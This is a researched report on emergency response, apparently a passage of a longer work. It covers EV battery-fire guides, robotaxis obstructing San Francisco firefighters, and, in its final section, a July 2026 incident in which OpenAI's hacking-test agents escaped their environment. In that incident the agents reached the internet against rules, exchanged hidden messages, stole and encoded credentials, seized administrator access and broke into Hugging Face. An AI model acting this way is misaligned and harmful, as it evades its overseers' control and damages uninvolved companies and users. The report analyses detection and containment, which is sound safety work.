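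Manufacturers explained well how to disconnect the high-voltage system, the electrical job a designer would think of first, but left out the energy that remains in the battery afterward. For damaged batteries, they mostly advised calling the manufacturer or keeping at least 50 feet clear around the vehicle, which the Board called "impractical at best".

### What became of the recommendations

The Board can investigate but cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. It made four, two of them to NHTSA. It recommended that NHTSA give a model credit in its government safety rating if the manufacturer had published a guide in the standard format, and that NHTSA bring together a coalition to continue research on stranded energy and thermal runaway, and publish the results.

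NHTSA (2021) replied in April that it would rather work directly with responders than put the guides into a rating meant for car buyers. It also preferred research open to everyone over a fixed coalition. NHTSA still listed both recommendations as open in mid-2026, although by then it had made the guides compulsory, which went further than the first recommendation. The Board had supported that change and said it was better than its own idea of using the ratings.

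The third recommendation was that manufacturers follow the standard format and add vehicle-specific information on fighting battery fires, preventing reignition, dealing with stranded energy before anyone moves the car, and storing it safely. By 2022, eight of the 22 had done so, twelve were making progress and two had not replied, according to Auto Recycling World's *Auto manufacturers incorporating NTSB recommendation on EVs*. Volkswagen, Volvo and Van Hool, which had produced three of the four worst guides, were among the eight. Tesla, which had made all four cars in the main investigations, was among the twelve. The improvement shows that manufacturers could supply the missing information without a long research programme, but only about a third had finished after more than a year of public pressure.

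The Board addressed its last recommendation to six organisations that train or represent firefighters and tow operators. It asked them to tell their members about the fire risks and make the available guidance accessible, according to School Transportation News' *NTSB*.

### The standard format

The format comes from ISO 17840, an international standard for the information that vehicle makers give to responders. It has separate parts for light-vehicle rescue sheets, heavy-vehicle rescue sheets, and the longer emergency response guide. The rescue sheet is for responders at the crash who need to get someone out. The guide covers whatever takes longer to explain, and it uses the same headings as the sheet so that readers can move between them.

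A rescue sheet starts with drawings of the vehicle, on which colours and symbols mark the parts a rescuer should avoid or may need to reach. These include the battery, the high-voltage cables, the airbags and their gas cylinders, and the places where a firefighter can cut the power. On the sheet for a car like the Wrangler 4xe, a crew can see within seconds that the battery is in the cabin. Both a firefighter about to cut through the rear of the car and the one holding the hose need to know that. The symbols mean the same thing for every make, so a crew can learn them once.

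The sheet and the guide then follow a fixed order:

1. identifying the vehicle
2. immobilising, stabilising and lifting it
3. disabling direct hazards
4. reaching the occupants
5. stored energy, liquids and gases
6. fire
7. submersion
8. towing, transport and storage
9. additional information
10. an explanation of the symbols

Even an early step like turning the car off can be easy to miss, because an electric car makes no engine noise and a crew cannot tell by listening whether it is on. Cundy includes a photograph of a Kia Niro's instrument panel with a green "READY" light, which means the battery can still supply power to the wheels. If nobody turns off and secures a car in this state, it may move while someone is working underneath.

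The order also corrects the weakness the Board found. Disabling the high-voltage system is the third step, and stored energy, fire, and storage have separate headings. A manufacturer with no guidance on reignition must now leave a visible gap or fill it with generalities.

### From a favour to a duty

For years, manufacturers voluntarily gave their guides to the NFPA, which posted them on its website. In April 2024, NHTSA proposed requiring manufacturers to file them, and it adopted the requirement on 20 December 2024. The rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; FMVSS No. 305a Electric-Powered Vehicles* (2024), replaced the technical safety standard for electric vehicles and created a separate regulation, Part 561, for the documents.

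Part 561 requires a rescue sheet and a guide for every model and model year of electric-powered car, truck and bus that the standard covers, including hybrids. *Rescue sheets and emergency response guides* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the guide to give in-depth information on fire, submersion, leaking fluids, towing, transport and storage. The guide must also serve second responders, whom NHTSA defines as workers who support first responders by cleaning up, towing vehicles or restoring services.

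Manufacturers mostly supported the duty to file guides but disputed two details, one of which was the deadline. NHTSA had proposed that they file before certifying that a vehicle meets federal standards. Volkswagen and an industry association objected that this would reveal pictures of new designs before their launch. Volkswagen added that no one outside the company would encounter the car on the road until it was on sale. NHTSA agreed and moved the deadline to just before the first sale or lease.

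The other dispute was about penalties. If NHTSA had put the duty in the safety standard, a missing or faulty document could have required a recall. Manufacturers argued that a paperwork error should not have that result. Under Part 561, a manufacturer that fails to file can face a court order or a civil penalty, but not a recall.

The rule survived a change of administration with a short delay. A Federal Register notice of February 2025, citing the new president's regulatory freeze, moved the effective date from 18 February to 20 March. The NHTSA text with the new effective date kept the compliance date for the guides at 22 December 2025. Small manufacturers and companies that finish or alter vehicles built by others have an extra year. In June, an amendment by NHTSA (2026) removed outdated cross-references from the technical standard but did not change the filing duty.

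Filing takes little work for a company that has just designed a vehicle. NHTSA (2025) estimated that 615 submissions under Part 561 would take 19,565 hours, or about 32 hours each, including technical documents that go only to the agency.

### Finding the right guide

Anyone can now look up the documents by make and model in a public NHTSA database. Unlike the railroads' AskRail app, it requires no registration. The National Volunteer Fire Council's July 2025 announcement, *NHTSA Launches Resource Giving Emergency Responders Easy Access to Electric Vehicle Information*, says that NHTSA also copied the older guides from the NFPA's website. According to International Fire and Safety Journal's *The new EV rescue sheet website every firefighter needs to know about*, the NFPA is closing its own collection, so crews will have one place to look.

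Responders still have to identify the vehicle. An electric car may have nothing on the outside except the manufacturer's badges, which a fire can destroy, whereas a chlorine tank car has a number on its placard. Federal rules require orange high-voltage cables and black-and-yellow warning marks on the battery, but a firefighter has to be dangerously close to see them. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked NHTSA to require standard permanent labels for emergency crews. The agency replied that it had not proposed such labels and that they were outside the scope of the rule, though some states require special licence plates. The fourth part of ISO 17840 specifies labels that show what powers a vehicle, but Part 561 adopts only the three parts on documents.

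NHTSA also does not edit what manufacturers submit. Manufacturers are responsible for filing the correct documents and updating them. The regulation sets the subjects and layout, so it can ensure that a guide has a section on fire, but it does not include a test of whether the advice would put out a fire. The duty applies only to models sold from the compliance date onward, so for a car built in 2017, a crew may find the guide that the Board criticised, unless the manufacturer has since revised it.

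### Too little training and no settled tactic

Guides are most useful to responders who have read one before. In January 2021, an NFPA manager told Claims Journal that the association had trained 250,000 of the roughly 1.2 million firefighters in the United States, most of them volunteers, to deal with electric-vehicle fires. A national survey by University of Alabama researchers, published in November 2022 and summarised by Cundy, found that over 40% of responders had no training on electric vehicles. Police officers and ambulance crews were the least likely to have any, although police are often the first to reach a crash. The survey is not directly comparable with the NFPA figure, because it asked about training from any source and included people who do not fight fires. Even if the survey's more favourable figure is right, many responders would be reading their first rescue sheet at the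 scene of a fire.

Trained crews also disagree about whether to pour water on a burning battery for hours or protect the surroundings and let it burn. Water cools the cells and may save nearby buildings, but crews need a great deal of it, and it produces contaminated runoff and can leave charged cells behind. Letting the battery burn uses up more of the stored energy but gives off toxic smoke for longer, which is hard to accept next to houses or when people are trapped.

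The crash of a Tesla Semi, an electric truck, in the mountains northeast of Sacramento on 19 August 2024 shows that the two approaches can be hard to tell apart. ABC News' *NTSB sends team to investigate California crash and lithium-ion battery fire* reported early on that firefighters were waiting for the battery to burn out. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in ABC News' *It took 50,000 gallons of water to put out Tesla Semi fire*, firefighters used about 50,000 gallons of water, and an aircraft dropped fire retardant around the truck as a precaution. Tesla sent a technical expert, and the freeway lanes stayed closed for 14 hours in one direction and 15 in the other (Biderman, 2024, *Tesla Semi Fire Required 50,000 Gallons of Water*). A rural department without hydrants could not have supplied 50,000 gallons from its engines, which typically carry 500 to 1,000 gallons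 each.

The U.S. Fire Administration's *Emergency Response to Electric Vehicle (EV) Incidents* (2025), which announced a new national guide in July 2025, acknowledged that credible guidance for responders was limited and that battery technology kept changing. The firefighters' union wrote the guide with funding from NHTSA. The guide gives crews a general procedure to train on, with manufacturers' guides as samples at the back. This is probably the right approach, because a crew can learn in advance to secure the car, look for the battery and watch for reignition, then use the rescue sheet for details specific to the model.

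### The tow yard

After the fire crew leaves, the tow operator takes over a vehicle that may catch fire again among dozens of others. *Electric Vehicle Emergency Response Guides Improving* reports that a Tesla reignited at a salvage yard in 2022, three weeks after its original fire, and that responders finally put it out by lowering it into a pit of water. Keeping 50 feet clear on every side of a damaged car takes more than a quarter of an acre. Few yards can spare that much space for weeks, especially for several cars at once.

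The tow operator also knows less than the fire crew did. The firefighters saw how long the battery burned, which parts of it the water reached and whether it was still hissing when they left. A manufacturer's guide can't include any of this. At Mountain View, the fire crew accompanied the tow truck, so the yard had firsthand warning. Elsewhere, the yard depends on somebody thinking to mention what the crew saw. Part 561 requires the manufacturer to publish storage instructions for the model, but it doesn't require anyone at the crash to tell the yard what happened to that particular battery.

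## Driverless cars that obstructed emergency crews

Unlike a damaged battery, a driverless car can drive into a fire scene by itself. Crews in San Francisco have found such cars on top of their hoses, across the station door and moving toward firefighters who were shouting at them to stop. Often only a remote employee can move the car, and the crew has to reach that employee by telephone or intercom. Driverless cars resemble AI agents more than a chlorine tank does, because software chooses each movement and the operator is somewhere else. They are easier to deal with than AI agents in one respect, because a crew can see whose car it is and the company that runs a robotaxi has usually developed its driving software too.

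Two companies ran driverless cars in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023: Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### What the fire department recorded

Just after four in the morning on 5 April 2022, Engine 12 was on its way to a fire when it met a garbage truck stopped in its lane. A Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat came the other way and stopped directly beside the truck. According to the San Francisco Fire Department report, the engine could not move until the garbage collector saw the problem and, without a telephone call, ran back and moved his truck.

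On 20 April 2023, another Cruise car entered an active fire scene on Sacramento Street and edged forward, close to firefighters and a supply hose. The officer in charge had a colleague stop it by wedging chocks against a front tyre, but the crew still needed Cruise to move it out of the way. A captain supplied the company's emergency number, and it took another 8 to 10 minutes for Cruise's remote operator to back the car out while the officer held up traffic.

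Reaching a person did not always get the car moved. On 9 May 2023, a Waymo car stopped behind a fire truck backing into its station. A firefighter pounded on the car's window until it opened and spoke to a Waymo attendant, who said that neither of them could move the car. The window then closed mid-conversation, and the truck had to drive around the block (Mission Local, 2023).

By June 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had counted 39 cases that year of robotaxis blocking its crews (SFist, *SF fire chief fumes over self driving robotaxis blocking first responders*, 2023). By 8 August, Mission Local had 55 of the department's reports, most of them written since May. The department filed the early ones as "Unusual Occurrence" reports, but in June it began calling them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues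 (2023) put the citywide total at almost 600 incidents since driverless operation began, including those that involved no emergency crew, and thought this was probably a fraction of the real number.

These counts cannot be converted into a rate, because the companies did not publish their own figures for unexpected stops. The reports also give only the firefighters' account, and they include some near misses and a few incidents from training drills. San Francisco's busiest fire engine alone answers about 9,100 calls a year, so the recorded cases affected a very small share of the department's work. But the fleets were also small, and Cruise's chief executive was telling investors that the city had room for several thousand of the company's cars, perhaps ten times as many as it had at the time.

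### Training the firefighters or training the cars

California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, questioned Waymo and Cruise on 7 August 2023 about their cars obstructing emergency crews. At the hearing, where Nicholson and colleagues presented the city's case, Waymo reported having trained 2,500 first responders, over 900 of them from San Francisco's police and fire departments. The training covered how the car reacts to lights and sirens, how to disconnect the power, how to cut passengers out and where to get help. Responders could also reach Waymo's staff quickly through a dedicated telephone line, a voice channel in the car or a QR code. Cruise cited its own classes and videos, and a state-approved interaction plan.

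The companies were sometimes less accommodating about individual incidents. After a mass shooting in the Mission District that June, someone at the scene was heard on video shouting that a Cruise car was blocking emergency vehicles. Cruise insisted that the car had behaved properly, according to SFist.

The city complained that each company taught its own course, with no common standard, and that the courses did not address the problems crews were having. A firefighter's request might pass from customer service to a remote adviser and then to a field team. Both companies had cited errors by their remote advisers when they reviewed sample incidents. A police officer directing traffic could wave a human driver on, but could not safely leave the intersection to discuss one car with a call centre. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, told the commission that "it is not our job to babysit their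 vehicles." The city wanted the companies to teach the cars to recognise caution tape and hand signals.

Three days later, the commission let both companies charge for rides throughout the city at all hours. In a motion to suspend the decision, the City and County of San Francisco noted that the commission had acknowledged that the cars had interfered with first responders. By October, the city's emergency managers were telling the companies where each active fire was and how far away to stay, according to a presentation by the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2023). Both companies reported improving their software, but the authority thought it was too early to know whether the improvements worked.

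### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She suffered serious injuries.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and that it found out about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate reported in January 2024 that its staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. By both accounts, Cruise's representatives knew about the dragging and did not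 mention it. The company also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the crash and partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case over a false report. Losing the permits hurt Cruise more than the fines, which were trivial for a company that had spent billions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

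### What an operator must give crews

Years before these incidents, the California DMV's 2018 rules required companies to have a remote operator available to help police whenever a driverless car was running (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*, 2018). The companies had to describe this arrangement in a law enforcement interaction plan, which is roughly a manufacturer's guide to a driverless vehicle.

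The current version is the First Responder Interaction Plan. Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must include pictures for identifying the car, the emergency telephone number, and instructions for approaching the car and telling whether it is driving itself. It must also explain how to:

- switch off the self-driving mode and confirm that it is off
- disconnect the electrical power
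- check for passengers and get them out, including where to cut
- fight a fire in the vehicle
- move the car off the road or have it towed

Much of this information also appears on an electric vehicle's rescue sheet. The company must publish the plan, tell local police and fire agencies where to find it before testing begins, and review it at least once a year in light of incidents with responders. It must also train those responders regularly, and the training must now cover cars stuck in a traffic lane.

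### The time limits in AB 1777

The legislature set stricter terms in a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The DMV adopted detailed rules that April and applied the same duties to commercial robotaxis in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The main deadlines are:

| What the company must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Answer its emergency telephone line | 30 seconds |
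| Connect a responder who uses the car's voice device to a person | 30 seconds |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area | 2 minutes after receiving the message |
| Give an agency what it needs to start sending such messages | 30 business days after the agency's notice |
| Send the DMV a police notice of a traffic violation | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent |

The person who answers must know the car's situation. According to FindLaw's copy of the law, that person must also be able to immobilise the car, let the responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. An attendant like the one on Webster Street, who answered but could do nothing, would no longer satisfy the law. A crew can use this line to have the car immobilised or moved, whereas the telephone number for a chemical shipment connects it to someone who knows the product.

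A dispatcher, police officer or firefighter can send an emergency geofencing message about an emergency area by ordinary means, giving an address, an intersection or coordinates and saying how long to keep away. The company must instruct its cars within two minutes, but the area doesn't have to be empty by then, and a stalled car may not be able to obey. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is worded more strictly: cars inside the zone must leave, no others may enter, and a company that violates the rule can lose part or all of its permit. But according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV had narrowed its definition of an "avoidance area" after complaints that its draft went beyond the law.

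The rules do not require every car to have a manual override that a firefighter can use. If a car has an override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. If it doesn't, the crew depends on the company's remote staff or a tow truck. In 2023, crews sometimes had to wait for the company even when the car had a steering wheel. That June, a Waymo car trapped a fire engine in its station for more than eight minutes while a company employee put the car into manual mode.

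A company must certify that it complies before the DMV will renew or reinstate its permit or let it expand. The DMV can also cut the company's fleet, area or hours. Police can issue a "notice of noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, but critics told the trucking magazine Land Line that AB 1777 does not specify what happens to the company afterward. A human driver who fails to yield to an ambulance in California pays $490 and gets a point on their licence.

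The requirement for a voice device may also face a legal challenge. The law blog Inside Global Tech suggests that it regulates vehicle design, which federal law may reserve for NHTSA.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened its traffic signals. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo, its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). Other cars waited for a reply in the middle of intersections. The power cut had also disrupted the cellular networks that connect the cars to the staff.

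At a city hearing in March 2026, officials described the effects of the outage. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so the larger figure may count some cars more than once.

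Waymo apologised and explained that a surge of requests from the cars had delayed both its remote staff's replies and answers on the first-responder hotline. In one case, the city waited almost an hour for a response. A call centre with enough staff for a normal evening can be far too small when hundreds of cars request help at once, which is also when firefighters are most likely to call. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) told NHTSA about a smaller incident in August 2023, when ten Cruise cars failed together in the North Beach district. That October, the transportation authority warned specifically about electricity and cellular outages.

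Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former NHTSA adviser, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo told the hearing that it had adjusted its software, given hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency. It would not say how many remote staff it had for each car, when it would add more, or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

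### Under the new rules

Complaints continued after the AB 1777 deadlines took effect. On 9 July 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported that NHTSA had identified a "pattern" of interference and was demanding a solution from the companies. The agency wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). The warning came too soon after 1 July to be evidence that California's rules had failed, and it also covered states where those rules do not apply. On 11 July, ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that a San Francisco supervisor wanted to fine companies whose cars impede emergency crews.

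In November, a video from San Francisco showed a Waymo car trying to get around police cars performing a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back the vehicles behind them (Woodard, 2026, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*). A telephone line is little use to an officer in a moving police car, even if somebody answers in 30 seconds. The car has to recognise what the police are doing, as San Francisco argued in 2023.

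The phone line does help when a car has stopped in the wrong place and someone is free to call. California has required companies to have a reachable human since 2018. Since July 2026, that person must also respond within 30 seconds and be able to move or immobilise the car, and the company's permit depends on both. The law makes no exception for busy periods, so Waymo would almost certainly have broken the 30-second limit if it had applied during the power cut. Companies that test cars without a driver must also report every immobilised car to the DMV each month, including how many minutes it stood there, how it was moved and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. In 2023, the city had to compile that information from firefighters' reports.

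## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, from the responders' side

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team shut out an intruder a week before anyone knew who was running it. The intruder was a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. The agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for help with the test.

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 problems in which a model must find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI explained in a technical report on 26 August that it had run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure its models' maximum capability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did some of it.

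### Two clocks

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence, but for most of July, neither knew the other was looking at the same agents.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents use leaked user tokens to create a repository on its platform | Around this time, an internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | | On-call staff trace an alert to the test and advise that stopping it is not required |
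| 5–7 July | | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuild it and resume testing |
| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face later recovered, on another company's machines | |
| 11 July | Agents enter its production systems | |
| 13 July | Security team cuts the agents' network access; last recovered action at 14:14 UTC | |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | |
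| 17 July | Receives an inquiry from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert at 12:03 UTC and starts stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Realises that its own agents were probably the intruder |
| 21 July | | Admits this publicly |

Seven days passed between containment on 13 July and identification on 20 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives a longer delay because it counts from the start of the break-in.

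After Hugging Face cut the agents off from its systems, OpenAI's tests kept running for six days before OpenAI began stopping them. Hugging Face could not switch off agents running on someone else's computers or warn an owner it had not identified.

### How Hugging Face stopped the agents

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate likely attacks from routine noise in its security alerts. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face credited this system with connecting the signals that exposed the break-in, but the connection came late. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze of a fuller report that Hugging Face issued on 27 July, explains that several monitoring tools had picked up signs of the attack, but Hugging Face had not given those alerts enough priority to understand the full extent of the attack while it was under way.

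The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put the detection on Saturday 11 July, the day the agents got in. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever the defenders closed one path. Closing paths one at a time was therefore not enough, and Hugging Face had to cut the network access, fix the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuild the compromised machines and revoke the stolen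 credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face also had some luck. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, later examined the agents' records at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that many agents' test runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every main coordinator the researchers identified. Partly for that reason, and partly because the agents weren't finding what they wanted, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply a day before the company cut the network access. Responders who see an agent slow down may think their own measures are working when its owner's test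 has run out of time and another may start the next day.

### Working out what the agents had done

Hugging Face eventually recovered 17,613 actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters on its replay page, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. By noze's daily figures, the agents took 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The actions on the first two days, almost 5,000 in total, came before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside those systems, according to the company's report as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

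The total is a minimum because Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, an isolated space for running programs, and could count only what it recovered. It used its own AI agents to go through the logs, build a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days.

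The list of credentials was probably the most urgent result, because Hugging Face could not revoke a credential it did not know the agents had taken. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The agents had encoded the rest, and Hugging Face found them only after working out how to reverse the encoding. OpenAI later reported that the agents had taken credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging, as well as dozens of keys to other companies' services.

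The agents did less damage than that access would have allowed. According to noze, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had reached five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. They had read an internal database but not changed it, and the company found no effect on customers' models or published software. OpenAI adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

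Some of this evidence was public. The security company HiddenLayer based its own analysis, *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, on more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories.

Hugging Face revised its account as it learned more. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that later edits to the 27 July report changed the stated length of the campaign and the description of the datasets. He thinks the first notice, which left open the effect on customers, had the right level of certainty for 16 July. Waiting for a settled account would have delayed the advice to users to replace their tokens.

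### Why hosted AI models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models hosted on their providers' servers, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face, they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. noze reports that the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, and that their safeguards treated analysing an attack the same as launching one.

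The filters worked roughly as their designers intended. A request to explain attack code looks the same whether the sender has just been attacked or wants to reuse the code. Unless the provider already knows who the customer is, it has little evidence beyond what the customer says, and an attacker can make the same claim.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The model decoded the agents' hidden files and helped build the tool that staff used to study the logs. Running the model locally also kept the logs, which contained credentials, in-house. Even if a hosted model had handled the requests, Hugging Face would have had to send those credentials to another company during the break-in.

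Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. That is easier for a company whose business is hosting AI models than for a hospital or a small software firm, which may have neither the hardware nor the expertise to run one. Hugging Face also said that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models and was sharing its experience with the providers.

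OpenAI has made one change, which it announced in its public admission (OpenAI, 2026). It brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which supports security teams in using its models for defence, and encouraged other defenders to apply. The programme will not help a team that has not heard of it before a break-in. It also covers only OpenAI's models, whereas the models noze names were Anthropic's, and noze reports no change by Anthropic.

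### What OpenAI had already noticed

OpenAI's first warning signs came about two months before the break-in. In May, agents in training started leaving notes for one another on an internal server that was only supposed to supply them with software packages. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access. Also on 26 May, more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems, other agents used leaked tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

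On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. OpenAI's report does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that staff expect agents in a hacking test to behave like hackers, which makes it harder to notice when they have gone beyond the test.

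A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the server. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July. The company resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents used the rebuilt server to reach the internet again.

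OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. But OpenAI's responders had identified the board on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Similarly, specialists at East Palestine knew about the tank cars while the commander did not.

### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to check on its own data. It had just read the disclosure, which described an intruder that seemed to be built on software for security research. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had found that agents in a security test had taken over one of its own servers. OpenAI still seems to have read the disclosure as a possible victim, though the connection looks obvious now.

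The alert on 19 July concerned suspicious activity in OpenAI's systems, and nothing about it pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating it, responders found that agents had been storing files in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation.

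The companies could make the match because OpenAI had preserved the files before removing them and Hugging Face knew which credentials it had replaced. If either record had been missing, the call on 20 July might have ended as a routine request.

The server name might have helped Hugging Face link the intrusion to OpenAI earlier. OpenAI does not report when Hugging Face found the name, or whether an outsider could have recognised it as OpenAI's. If Hugging Face had recognised it on 13 July and reached the right person, OpenAI might have stopped the tests six days earlier.

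By then, Hugging Face had filed a police complaint against an unidentified intruder. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Whether the law required OpenAI to notify anyone is a separate question.

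### Shutting the agents down

On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to get from the first alert to stopping the test. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from one of its storage services and created a new administrator account. The shutdown then went in this order:

1. On the evening of 19 July (UTC), responders began stopping ExploitGym runs and disabling the test.
2. In the first hours of 20 July, they ended six sets of processes that the agents had started, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.
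3. Later that day, they blocked the test from launching at all and, at first, cut off all outbound network access from the research environment. They also blocked access to the package server, which OpenAI later removed from that environment.
4. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down the model files.
5. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.
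6. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

OpenAI also rebuilt the compromised systems. It is hard to be sure that an agent is completely off. OpenAI owned the models, the machines and the logs, but still missed one running copy for six days, until it was found on 29 July.

The emergency on 19 July had itself begun with residual access. Agents had broken into the package server again on 13 July and taken the material it used to create administrator credentials. They left a copy of that material, with the code for using it, in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. Six days later, during a separate test, agents running on a different unreleased model found the copy and used it to make themselves administrators.

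Deleting the first agents' accounts would not have prevented this, because whoever held the material could create new ones. OpenAI had to replace the underlying key, and it could not have known to do so on 13 July because it had not noticed the theft.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its training and testing. It aims to have the system notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams then cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

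On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule would require a reason to continue. The alert that day was real, so they should have paused the run.

OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the estimate is the company's own, made when it already knew what to look for. Even without that monitoring, OpenAI had two useful alerts before the break-in. Staff responded to the second by rebuilding the server, then restarted the tests within two days. The duty to pause may therefore matter more than earlier detection, if someone also decides when it is safe to resume.

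The time limits apply only inside OpenAI. Its new response plan will clarify who makes decisions about notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but OpenAI has not published a deadline for notifying them. Under the new rule, a company in Hugging Face's position could still wait a week to hear from OpenAI, though ideally the agents would have stopped long before then.

### Modal, Organization 1 and JFrog

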